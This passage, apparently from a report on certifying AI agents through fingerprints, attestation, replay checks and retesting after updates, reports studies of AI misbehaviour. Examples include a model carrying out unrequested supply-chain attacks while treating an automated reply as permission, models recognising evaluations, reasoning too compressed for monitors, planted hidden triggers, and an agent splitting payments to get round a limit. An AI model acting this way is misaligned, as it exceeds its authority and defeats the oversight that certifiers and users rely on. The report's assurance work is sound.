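| Replay or behavioural comparison | That outputs resemble the certified model's | Someone with an authentic copy, or earlier outputs for comparison | Rare differences escape, and an unchanged model can also vary |

A version label reveals an upgrade if the provider announces it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) builds an "algorithmic fingerprint" from the model's hash, version tag and configuration. If a regulator approved version 2.1 and the agent runs 3.0-beta, the mismatch reveals the violation. But this only works if the recorded tag is true, because an operator who runs 3.0-beta and records 2.1 passes the check.

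Providers may serve something other than the advertised model to save money, for example by using a "quantised" copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits and is cheaper to run. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that quantised and fine-tuned copies can perform worse and be less safe, and that users typically can't inspect the weights. Providers can also serve the wrong model by mistake, as when one served Gringras a different version of Gemini.

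### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the computer's operating system cannot access. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running there. The processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the code and configuration loaded at the start. The outsider sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and the measurement. The outsider then confirms that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement equals the approved one, and that the random number is the one just sent, which rules out an old report.

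Bicakci would use attestation when a language model helps score grant applications. Each application would get a signed record that links the document as received, the cleaned-up text the model read, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the resulting score. The invoice agent could produce a similar record for every payment. Bicakci stresses that attestation shows only how the system produced the score, not that the score was fair.

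*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) reports an experiment that joins the hardware report to a record of what an agent did. The agent's own software writes its activity log, so if someone has replaced the model, the log can be complete and correctly signed and still describe a system that wasn't running. Sokolov's protocol puts a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh random number inside the signed hardware report, so nobody can change the outcome without invalidating the report.

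| Test case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected state, fresh random number | "Attested" |
| A different value in place of the model's measurement | "Contested" |
| An old report sent in answer to a new request | "Expired" |
| A forged outcome attached to a genuine report | Rejected |

All four cases came out as designed, but several parts were stand-ins. A program emulated the security chip. The "measurement" of the model was a made-up value, not one computed from a model file. The action record was synthetic, and a short script replaced the full verification software. Sokolov therefore claims that the protocol is feasible but does not claim a hardware guarantee. Even with real hardware, users would have to trust the chip maker and trust that the verifier is independent. The operator would also have to include the model file in the measurement, which not all deployments do today.

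According to the documentation reviewed in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock offered attested model runs through its model interface as of May 2026, although Google and Amazon sell protected machines. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attestation. The review covered Bedrock in less depth and left out Microsoft's Azure. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in protected hardware under a publicly verifiable policy, which specifies the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt.

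Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using hardware attestation to show that the weights and code in use are the same as those evaluated. They doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A manufacturer worried about a careless provider faces a weaker adversary, but it still has to check the tools separately, because an agent can gain a new tool while its model runs on properly attested hardware.

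### Replaying past work

In a replay check, a verifier takes an input the agent has already handled, runs the declared model on it again with the same settings, and compares the two outputs. Zhou applies the zero-failure bound to these comparisons. If n randomly chosen checks all pass, then at confidence 1 − α the share ε of inputs on which the outputs would differ too much is limited by

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

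After 100 passed checks, the limit is about 3.0% at 95% confidence. (Zhou's own table uses 99% confidence, which gives 4.5%.)

The bound depends on demanding assumptions. The checks must be independent random samples of the agent's real work, and the model must not change between them. The operator must not be able to recognise a check and send it to the genuine model. The recorded inputs must be authentic, so Zhou has the sender of each input sign it too. The verifier needs access to the same version of the model, which for a closed model requires the provider's cooperation.

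Even when all this holds, a deliberate attack could do harm while staying well below 3%. Suppose someone has altered the invoice agent's model to misbehave only on invoices from a fraudster's company, which make up one in a thousand. The altered model would pass 100 random checks about 90% of the time. Zhou planted hidden triggers in three small open models and found that as few as ten prompts exposed about 99% of them, because the alteration had also changed the models' ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether subtler methods would escape detection.

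An unchanged model can also fail replay. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at the setting meant to make outputs repeatable, and measured the share of character positions at which two outputs agreed. Repeated answers averaged 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.617 for GPT-4.1, and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, which is only slightly above the 0.114 average for answers from different models. The paper reports 5,400 calls, which doesn't match its description of 100 prompts with ten repetitions on nine models (9,000 calls). The ranking covers older models, and a provider's hardware and software can affect repeatability as much as the model does.

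This variation makes the simple formula unreliable. At the best threshold for the character score, the share of genuine pairs rejected and the share of false pairs accepted add up to about 43%. Even if a genuine model passed each check 99% of the time, it would pass all 100 checks in a series only about 37% of the time. For most rented models, a verifier would therefore have to allow some mismatches and use a test that compares typical behaviour.

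The character score is also a poor guide to what matters in a payment. Two notes to the clerk that differ only in the sum, €4,200 or €4,800, match at almost every position. The manufacturer should therefore compare the payment commands as well, though these are less useful for identifying the model because different models may issue the same command. JSON, a structured data format often used for such commands, separated the models least of the six kinds of task in Zhou's study.

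When several agents work in sequence and one of them can't be replayed, the evidence for every agent after it is weaker. If the manufacturer's new harness has one agent read the invoice and another decide on the payment, and only the second can be replayed, a successful replay shows that the second agent handled its input correctly, but not that the first ran the certified model or read the right amount.

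### Detecting changes from outside

Researchers have developed statistical tests for models that customers can reach only through an interface. The test by Zhu and colleagues compares a provider's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own computer. If the two models are the same, the provider's answer should be equally likely to fall at any rank among the copy's answers. The test detected quantised, harmfully fine-tuned and fully substituted models, and its queries are hard for a provider to distinguish from normal use. Customers can use it only for models with open weights, because it needs a local copy.

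*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, a method that doesn't need a copy of the model. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's most likely next words are nearly tied. A tiny change to the model can change which word is most likely, so the tester repeats these prompts and watches for a shift in the answers. In tests on deliberately small changes, B3IT cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only outputs. The manufacturer would have to collect the first answers during the certification tests. If it started later, after an unannounced update, it would be comparing new answers with those of the wrong model.

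A provider might also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a way to detect this. Simply comparing outputs with those of the advertised model raises false alarms, because honest providers also alter outputs, for example through an undocumented system prompt or a penalty on repeated words. These settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution produces some answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give. The method looks for these unlikely answers, and its developers report that it detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

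The undocumented settings that *API-TAIL* is designed to ignore could still matter for the invoice agent. A provider can legitimately change the default system prompt, but doing so also changes the certified configuration. To detect this, a customer needs a test for any kind of change, such as B3IT, which will raise more alarms. Neither kind of test shows whether the new behaviour is less safe.

### Test results that nobody has signed

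Even with reliable proof of which model is running, someone must connect that proof to the test results. Ansari found that Amazon, OpenAI and Google had all offered customers tools for evaluating models, but that none cryptographically signed the results. A customer therefore can't prove to an auditor that a score from such a tool is unaltered or belongs to a particular version.

Anthropic and Google sign their models' intermediate reasoning so that their systems can recognise it when a customer sends it back. According to Ansari, these signatures protect continuity within the provider's own service but do not give outsiders proof they can verify.

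The manufacturer's testers can fill much of the gap themselves. In AgentHub's design, every piece of evidence carries the agent's version and the hash of its manifest, along with the test method, the inputs and settings, and hashes of the outputs. If the testers sign such a record for all 300 scenarios, an auditor can later confirm that nobody has edited or replaced a transcript. The signature would not reveal any failed runs that the testers left out before signing. Bicakci cites research on a stronger option, which is to run the tests in protected hardware so that outsiders can verify which model was tested.

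### What lies outside the fingerprint

The invoice agent's behaviour can change even if its fingerprint stays the same. It keeps a memory of earlier invoices, so a false note there that a supplier has a new bank account could affect every later payment to that supplier. It reads emails and order records that other people write. It also relies on remote services whose owners can alter them, and on a model whose provider may change the serving software without notice.

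A hash that covered the agent's memory would be useless, because the memory changes after almost every invoice. The manufacturer can instead fix the rules for the memory by including in the fingerprint the program that decides what the agent stores, who may write to its memory, and how long a note lasts. The testers can then state whether they ran the scenarios with an empty memory or a realistic one. An instruction file that the agent can edit also belongs in the fingerprint, because editing it amounts to changing the agent's rules.

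The rest requires logs. Zhou's log stores hashes of the inputs and outputs at each step, so an investigator can later find where the false note entered, though the agent may already have paid the fraudster by then.

### Too fine or too coarse

If the fingerprint includes the date format in the log file, a trivial edit to that format voids the certificate and stops payments. Frequent stoppages will tempt staff to approve new fingerprints without checking them. If the fingerprint includes only the names of the model and tools, someone could raise the payment limit without changing it. Gertler and colleagues recommend requiring a small core of settings in every record and adding others for each field of use, because recording every setting would make systems impossible to compare.

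Zhou calculates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls the signing time negligible at under 0.1 milliseconds per operation. Retesting would add much more work, since rerunning 300 scenarios each time would mean 156,000 runs a year. If the issuer signs each new version without retesting, the certificate will cover the current version but rely on tests of an earlier one.

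To reduce the work, Zhou suggests letting a certificate cover a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool. The certificate then covers minor updates automatically, including any that introduce a fault. A range may be acceptable for a tool that looks up exchange rates, but the manufacturer should name the exact version of its payment tool.

With a separate hash for each component, the certificate can specify in advance how to respond to each kind of change. For example, a change to the payment tool could stop all payments, a change to the prompt could require retesting, and a change to the log format could need only a note. A hash shows only that a component changed, so how much to retest has to be decided from other evidence.

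### Expiry and revocation

A certificate can become invalid even if the agent does not change, for instance because someone discovers a new kind of attack. In *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a certificate contains the permitted scope, the version of the policy applied, a hash of the full audit file, an expiry date and a revocation status. The authority can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a change in regulation.

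The gateway can check expiry on its own by comparing the certificate's expiry date with today's. To check for revocation, it needs information from the issuer, which either publishes a list of withdrawn certificates or answers queries about individual ones. If the gateway fetches a new list every hour, a revoked agent may continue for up to an hour, or up to about 400 runs at the very large company with 10,000 runs a day. The company must also decide what the gateway does when the list is unavailable. Blocking payments would let a network fault delay suppliers' money, but allowing them would let an attacker who can cut the connection keep a revoked agent running.

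Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a missed revocation. If the issuer makes each one valid for, say, a day and renews it automatically unless there is a reason not to, a certificate that should have been revoked expires within a day. The same idea can apply to single tools. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed manifest that lists a tool's version, operations and permissions, and limits how long the permissions last. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a design ready for use.

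An automatically renewed certificate may be issued today on the basis of tests from last year. It therefore needs two expiry dates, one for the signed document and one for the test results, and renewal should extend only the first. If the invoice agent's tests are valid for six months, the gateway should refuse payments after that, even if the certificate was signed an hour ago and every hash matches.

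## What evidence carries over when the agent is updated?

The provider of the invoice agent's model releases a new version and will soon switch off the old one. The harness stays the same. The finance director wants to keep counting her 290 passes as evidence because she assumes that a newer model is at least as safe as the one it replaces.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, show that safety results for one version of an agent may not hold for the next. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI put GPT-6 Astra through a simulated security exercise before its release. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in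 none. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the exercise. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval.

AISI had switched off the filters that should block such attacks, so the rates don't apply to the product on sale. Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation. Because the figures are for completed attacks, some of the increase could come from greater skill.

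In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. When OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, though OpenAI cautions that models may recognise an evaluation. OpenAI also found Astra much more robust to prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the model reads. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left out less favourable independent findings that appear in the system card.

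Both sets of results can be correct. Like "97% safe", "Astra is safer than Sol" doesn't specify the situations or what counts as failure. A new version may resist hidden instructions in invoices better than the old one and still overstep its authority more often. OpenAI later suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* gives this kind of behaviour as the reason.

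Evidence from an old model can also become weaker when the new model is more skilled. AISI built a hardened copy of a company network, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to take it over. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, with their safeguards off and a better starting position than AISI had intended. The manufacturer's tests of its €5,000 limit hold regardless of the model only if the agent has no other way to pay. A sandbox that contained the old model might not contain the new one, so testers should retest even an unchanged sandbox.

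*Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, by Zang, gives an example from ordinary business use. After a customer moved its agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the agent's resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71%. Zang attributes the drop to the newer model following instructions more literally, including those hidden in documents. The post comes from Promptfoo, which makes testing software, and doesn't give the number of tests. It offers a plausible account of how an upgrade can make an agent less safe, but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

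### Three rules for an updated agent

The strictest rule is that any change voids the certificate. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates come close to this, because a change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate them. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer must then submit the updated agent and a new supporting argument, and the certifier reruns its private tests. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor updates but don't define "minor".

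This rule spares everyone from predicting which changes matter, but it requires a great deal of retesting and can discourage useful repairs. A manufacturer that would lose its certificate by fixing a security hole may postpone the fix.

A more lenient rule keeps the safety argument but measures its probabilities again. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes an argument built from contracts. Each layer of checks guarantees something with a certain probability, and the next layer relies on that guarantee. For the invoice agent, G₁ could be that the decision follows the payment rules, G₂ that the order records are current, and G₃ that the bank tool pays the approved sum exactly once. Then

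Pr(safe) = Pr(G₁) × Pr(G₂ | G₁) × Pr(G₃ | G₁, G₂)

With invented values of 98%, 99% and 99.9%, the product is 96.9%. If a new model lowers the first value to 95%, the product falls to 94.0%. The manufacturer can't assume that the other two values stay the same, because the new model might also write payment commands that the bank tool handles badly, so it has to estimate all three from new runs. It can reuse the design of the argument, but it needs nearly as much testing as before.

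Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, propose deciding separately for each piece of evidence. A test result e supports a claim φ only under certain premises, such as an unchanged approval policy or an unchanged interface to the bank. They call this set of premises R(e, φ). After an update,

e still supports φ if every premise in R(e, φ) still holds

If nobody can tell whether a premise holds, the result gives no support until someone finds out. A "defeater", such as a newly discovered fault, can also cancel the support. Old failures remain relevant, so a company can't drop an embarrassing result by declaring that it no longer applies.

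Cho and Gupta give the invented example of an invoice-checking procedure that has passed 12 checks, three each on identity and permissions, document reading, tax calculation, and the audit log. A new version of the tax library then rounds differently. Only the tax checks depend on rounding, so the company repeats those three and keeps the other nine results. If each check costs k and working out the dependencies costs h, reusing the nine results saves 9k − h.

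The list of premises may be incomplete, though. In another of Cho and Gupta's examples, a test confirms that a backup file exists and has the right checksum. After a database upgrade, both premises remain true, but the backup can no longer be restored. The rule would wrongly keep the old result because nobody had listed restoration as a premise. Cho and Gupta ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that older methods for choosing which software tests to repeat might do equally well with the same information.

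Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes software that carries claims forward automatically. Each claim refers to the hash of a model or dataset, and rules compute a combined system's claims from those of its parts. Under one suggested rule, two models that vote together receive the lower of their robustness scores. Such a rule needs its own evidence, since a combination can do worse than its parts. For example, the science agents that Lee and colleagues tested often gave harmful answers that the model alone refused to give.

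The table applies the three rules to the invoice agent.

| Change (illustration) | Any change voids the certificate | The argument survives, the probabilities don't | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Repeat all 300 scenarios | Estimate every rate again from new runs | Repeat every scenario that depends on the model; keep tests of the payment tool alone |
| New rounding in the tax library | Repeat all 300 | Estimate the rates that the calculation affects | Repeat the tax scenarios and some complete runs |
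| New date format in the log | Repeat all 300 | Nothing, if no other part reads the log | Nothing, if no other part reads the log |

For a new model, the three rules require almost the same work, because nearly every result depends on what the model does. The choice of rule matters much more for small changes to the harness.

### How far can the failure rate move?

A company might hope to avoid grading new runs by measuring how much the agent's behaviour has changed. Let P_old and P_new be the probability distributions of complete runs for the two versions, on the same mix of invoices. The total variation distance between them is

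TV = max_A |P_old(A) − P_new(A)| = ½ Σₓ |P_old(x) − P_new(x)|

Here A stands for any set of runs and x for a single run. The distance is 0 if the two versions behave identically and 1 if they have no run in common. Since the failed runs form one such set,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + TV

Suppose the old version pays 80% of invoices, refers 18% to the clerk and leaves 2% untouched. The new version pays 78%, refers 19% and leaves 3%. The distance between the two sets of outcomes is half the sum of the differences (2 + 1 + 1), or 2 percentage points. But "pays" includes payments to the wrong account, so the new version could make many more of those without changing the distance. The comparison gives a valid bound on failures only if it includes everything the scoring rule takes into account.

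Comparing complete runs would satisfy that condition, but the distance is then very hard to estimate. If an agent takes 12 steps with ten equally likely options at each, it has a trillion possible runs. Two samples of 300 runs would almost certainly have none in common, so the distance calculated from the observed frequencies would be 100%, even for two identical versions. Harmless changes also increase the distance. A model that words every note to the clerk differently is at a distance of nearly 100% from the old one, even if it makes the same payments.

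Small differences also accumulate. If the new version's choice at each step is within a distance δ of the old version's, whatever has happened so far, then after T steps

TV ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

With δ = 1%, the limit is 11% after 12 steps and 87% after 200, which is useless. Estimating δ is also hard because the steps of a run aren't independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* lists statistical methods that work despite this dependence, but nobody has yet extended them to the contracts of an agent whose runs vary in length.

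The manufacturer can get a more practical bound by running both versions on the same random invoices and comparing only the outputs that affect the score, such as the account, the sum and the decision to involve the clerk. The failure rate can't rise by more than the share of all invoices on which these outputs differ. If they match on all 300 invoices in a sample, that share is at most 1.0% at 95% confidence. Adding this to the old bound of 5.6% gives a bound of 6.6% for the new version, provided the original 300 invoices were also a random sample. The combined confidence is at least 90%, because each bound has a 5% risk of being wrong.

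This comparison needs no grader for the payments, although someone still has to judge the notes to the clerk. It does need the old version's outputs, so the manufacturer should record them before the provider switches that version off.

### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

The manufacturer runs the new version on the 300 certified scenarios and again gets 290 passes. The following table, which uses invented numbers, compares the two versions' results scenario by scenario.

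| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 287 | 3 |
| Old version failed | 3 | 7 |

The update fixed three failures and introduced three new ones, so the pass rate stayed the same. If the old failures were missing notes and the new ones are duplicate payments, the agent has still become more dangerous. Someone should therefore read every new failure. Under the floors that Hsu and colleagues propose, one breach of a safety rule would be enough to withhold approval.

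Some of the six changes may be due to chance. Running both versions several more times on those six scenarios would help show which differences persist.

The usual test for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the scenarios whose result changed. If an update doesn't affect the failure rate, new failures and repairs are equally likely. With six changes, the probability that all six are new failures is then 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and the probability that at least five are is about 11%. Six changes are therefore significant evidence of a decline at the 5% level only if all six are new failures.

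To show that the update is no worse, the manufacturer needs a non-inferiority test, a one-sided version of the equivalence test that Gringras used. It asks whether the data rule out a rise larger than a chosen margin m. If both versions truly fail at rate p, the number of independent runs per version is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of accepting an update that is worse by the full margin. The value 0.842 gives an 80% chance of clearing an update that is exactly as good as the old version. For p = 5% and m = 2 percentage points, n is about 1,470. (The 440 runs per harness calculated earlier assumed a lower failure rate and two identical test results, so they left no room for chance differences.)

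With 300 runs per version, the manufacturer could rule out only a rise of more than about 4.4 points. Ruling out a rise of more than 1 point would take about 5,900 runs per version. Large rises take far fewer runs to detect. One as big as AISI measured, from 6.3% to 29.2%, would usually show up with about 30 runs per version, if the testers had thought to include the situation in which it occurs.

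Running both versions on the same scenarios can save a lot of work. If only a share d of the scenarios change their result, the formula becomes

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

For d = 2%, as in the table, the manufacturer would need about 310 randomly chosen scenarios. This figure is rough because it is based on only about six changes. The saving shrinks if the model's answers vary a lot from run to run.

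If the margin allows each version's failure rate to be 2 percentage points higher than the last version's, five approved updates could raise the rate from 5% to 15%. The manufacturer should therefore compare every new version with the one originally certified, or with a fixed limit.

### Full retest, partial retest or record only

The table sorts typical changes to the invoice agent. It is an illustration, and a different agent could need a different list.

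| Treatment | Changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest | New model version; rewritten payment rules in the prompt; new division of work between model calls; new tool that can move money or alter bank details | The change can affect decisions in any scenario or create new kinds of harm |
| Partial retest | New tax library; new code in the payment tool; edited description of the supplier search; higher or lower payment limit | The change affects a known group of scenarios |
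| Record only | New date format in the log; new key for signing certificates; longer storage of old logs | No decision or payment depends on the changed part |

Some changes that reduce an agent's authority are less safe than they look. If the limit is lowered from €5,000 to €3,000, for example, the agent might split a €4,800 invoice into two payments to complete its task. The manufacturer therefore needs new scenarios with amounts between the two limits, as it would after raising the limit.

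A new model can also weaken safeguards that have not changed. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning is shorter and more compressed than Sol's, which leaves monitoring software less to analyze. If the manufacturer uses software to monitor the model's reasoning, it should retest that software with the new model.

After a partial retest, a few complete runs can catch a dependency the testers overlooked, but only if its effect is large. If the testers can't tell which scenarios a change affects, they should repeat every scenario.

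The certificate should state from the start how each kind of change will be treated, because a vendor that classifies each update after making it will be tempted to call it minor.

### Rules that ordinary tasks never trigger

After upgrading a model, developers often shorten its instructions, since a more capable model may need less guidance. They delete a sentence, rerun the usual tasks, and leave the sentence out if the agent still succeeds. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) tested how this practice affects rules about permission.

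The study used 12 sets of instructions for actions such as unlocking a door or streaming video from a living-room camera. The camera instructions explain how to start the stream and require the consent of everyone who lives in the home. Every request in the tests used to shorten the instructions was authorised, so deleting the consent rule made no difference to the results.

If a condition holds in every test, an agent that checks it and an agent that ignores it can produce identical results, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. To find it, Zhan and colleagues kept the requested action the same and changed one fact, such as whether a resident had withdrawn consent.

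Shortening the instructions removed between 94.5% and 97.9% of them, depending on the model. The agents still completed authorised tasks at about the same rate. But on 432 unauthorised requests, they carried out 265 forbidden actions with the shortened instructions, up from 38 with the full ones. The count rose from 0 to 43 out of 108 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 36 to all 108 for Gemma 4, a smaller model.

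Zhan and colleagues propose two separate requirements for deleting instructions. Success on authorised tasks may fall by no more than 10 percentage points, and no forbidden action may occur in the tests of unauthorised requests. Averaging the two would let good task performance hide a breach.

They also moved the permission rules out of the prompt and into a program that checks each action before it happens. This prevented all forbidden actions in the test, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 27 of 36 authorised tasks, down from 34, and failed the first requirement. The program hadn't blocked any of the authorised actions the model proposed, so the drop came from the model, mostly because it refused tasks. Combining the program with a prompt about responsibilities met both requirements for all four models, but GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed with one more refusal.

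The study has only 12 sets of instructions, each with a few variants and repeated runs. If the 12 sets count as the independent observations, a result with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. Most of the tests ran in a simulated home, and none involved an attacker.

The invoice agent could have the same problem. Suppose its prompt forbids payment to a newly changed bank account until the clerk confirms that account. If every test invoice uses a confirmed account, the agent can stop following this rule and still pass all 300 scenarios. The manufacturer needs to test the agent on pairs of invoices that differ only in whether the clerk has confirmed the account.

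### Agents that modify themselves

Under a strict fingerprint rule, an agent that rewrites its own tools or procedures would void its certificate with its first edit. The company would then have to decide which version may run while the agent keeps changing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that check permissions. They started with a correct program and had a language model edit it repeatedly, usually to reduce the cost of running it. One edit saved money by having the program remember that a user had permission and check again only when the user's access token changed. The edited program passed all the original tests.

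Zhang and colleagues then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw permission without changing the token. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe because they kept acting on permissions that no longer existed, although all had passed every earlier test. The originals remained correct because they checked permission every time.

In a second experiment with 48 series of edits, the software kept an archive of earlier programs and chose the one with the best score. In some series it kept using scores from before the rule change, while in others it retested the archived programs. The table shows the results after 60 edits.

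| Scores used to choose the program | Unsafe on the main tests | Unsafe on separately written tests | Fully correct on the separately written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Scores from new tests | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In all 22 unsafe cases, the archive already contained a correct program, but the software selected an unsafe one because it had a better old score. The three remaining failures in the second row came from combinations of events that the main tests didn't cover.

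Retesting helps only if the software acts usefully on the result. A common rule is to keep the current program when no proposed replacement passes. Zhang and colleagues started from 42 programs that were already failing and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose repairs. In 6 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 with Sonnet, the current program and both proposed repairs failed. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running every time, while returning to the original restored safety every time. If the rules have changed, even an old program has to pass the new tests before it runs again. If no program passes, the agent should stop.

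Repairs also worked better when they started from the original program. After six rounds of edits by three other models, 14 of the 42 failing programs were still unsafe when the models edited the current version, compared with one when they edited the original.

Self-improvement still helped under these controls. In a larger set of experiments, programs under full testing ended up correct and cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests. But Zhang and colleagues began with programs known to be correct, assumed that the tests were sound, and kept the editing model fixed. An agent that can rewrite its own tests or the model that edits it would need separate controls.

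An agent can also change through experience, even if nobody edits its code. The invoice agent might note that one supplier's invoices were correct despite missing delivery records, and later assume the same of all suppliers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes how harmless information becomes unsafe when an agent gives it wider scope or more authority. The survey found little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts adapting again. Deleting the original note may not help if the agent has already turned it into a general rule.

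For agents like these, a certificate could cover the procedure for accepting changes. It would specify who controls the tests, what must pass before a new version runs, and what happens when nothing passes. The tests also need fresh scenarios, and a stricter pass mark if the agent proposes many versions, because each version is another chance to pass by luck.

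## How do other industries treat a changed version of a certified product?

Car makers already hold certificates for the way they handle changes. Under *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), an authority assesses a manufacturer's whole procedure for software updates, including how it decides whether an update affects an approved vehicle. Aviation, computer security and medicine also have rules for changed versions of approved products.

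To see how the four systems differ, suppose a supplier withdraws a software library that filters noise out of sensor readings, and the manufacturer replaces it with another company's library that does the same job. The readings could be of airspeed in an aircraft, steering force in a car, tampering in a smart card or heartbeats in a heart monitor.

### Aviation software and its tools

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft, and DO-330 covers the tools developers use to build and check that software. US and European aviation authorities enforce both through certification. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) describes the rules and asks what they can teach people who govern AI.

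DO-178C has five assurance levels, from A to E. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. At this level, every system requirement must link to more detailed requirements, then to code and tests, and every piece of code must link back to a requirement. Code that doesn't link to a requirement is called "extraneous" and counts as a defect in the application, even if it works.

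These links help engineers see what a change affects. For the new library, they could follow the links from its code to the airspeed requirements and repeat the tests for those requirements. A general-purpose library may also contain extraneous code, such as functions that no requirement calls for.

DO-330 matters if the library is part of a tool, such as a program that checks test results. A tool's qualification covers one version, used in one environment, with a stated set of requirements. Zietsman takes three cases from Pothon and colleagues' 2013 guide to the standard.

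| What has changed | What happens to the qualification |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It remains valid |
| Only the environment, such as the computer the tool runs on | It remains valid if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool itself | The applicant must requalify the tool, after an analysis of which earlier evidence still holds |

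The applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. If it can't, the qualification lapses, even if nobody has found a fault.

Zietsman adds that a change, whatever its size, requires requalification only if it affects how the tool's output supports the certification. This seems to conflict with the table's last row, where any change to the tool requires requalification. The two rules are compatible only if the analysis may conclude that nothing needs repeating.

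### Road vehicles

Under the UN regulation, an authority certifies the manufacturer's update procedure for up to three years and separately approves each type of vehicle. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that it audits the manufacturer's management system and interviews the people involved. Such an audit can show that a company has a sound method for judging updates, but not that it judged every update correctly.

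The regulation identifies software by an RXSWIN ("RX Software Identification Number"), where X is the number of another UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification of RXSWIN format* gives the example of RX79SWIN, which represents the software relevant to a vehicle's approval under Regulation No. 79, on steering.

The original text, available in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, also requires a register for each RXSWIN that lists the software versions before and after every update, with checksums or hashes. The RXSWIN has to change only if a modification leads to an extended or new approval. If the new steering library has no effect on the approval, RX79SWIN stays the same and the register records the new version and its hash.

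An inspector can therefore look up the approval by its number and find the exact code in the register. The invoice agent's certificate could work the same way. A new date format in the log would change the detailed fingerprint but not the approval number, so payments could continue.

The vehicle manufacturer assesses an update first. It must identify other systems that depend on the updated one, check whether the update adds or enables functions, and consider whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. It must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents. The authority can either accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for another test report.

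If the manufacturer wrongly concludes that the new library doesn't affect steering, the authority may not hear about the change at the time. But the manufacturer must document the purpose of every update, the systems it may affect, and whether the manufacturer sought approval, so the authority could find the mistake later in those records.

RXSWINs were optional in the original regulation. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026 for all countries that apply it (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). These amendments make RXSWINs mandatory, according to working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Some practical questions remain open, including one Japan raised in September 2026 about whether an authority that had not granted the approval should have access to the manufacturer's register.

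### Security products

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards. A certificate covers the version the evaluators examined. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* distinguishes this "certified" version from a "changed" version, which differs from it in some way, and a "maintained" version, which has gone through an approved maintenance process. The original certificate also applies to a maintained version.

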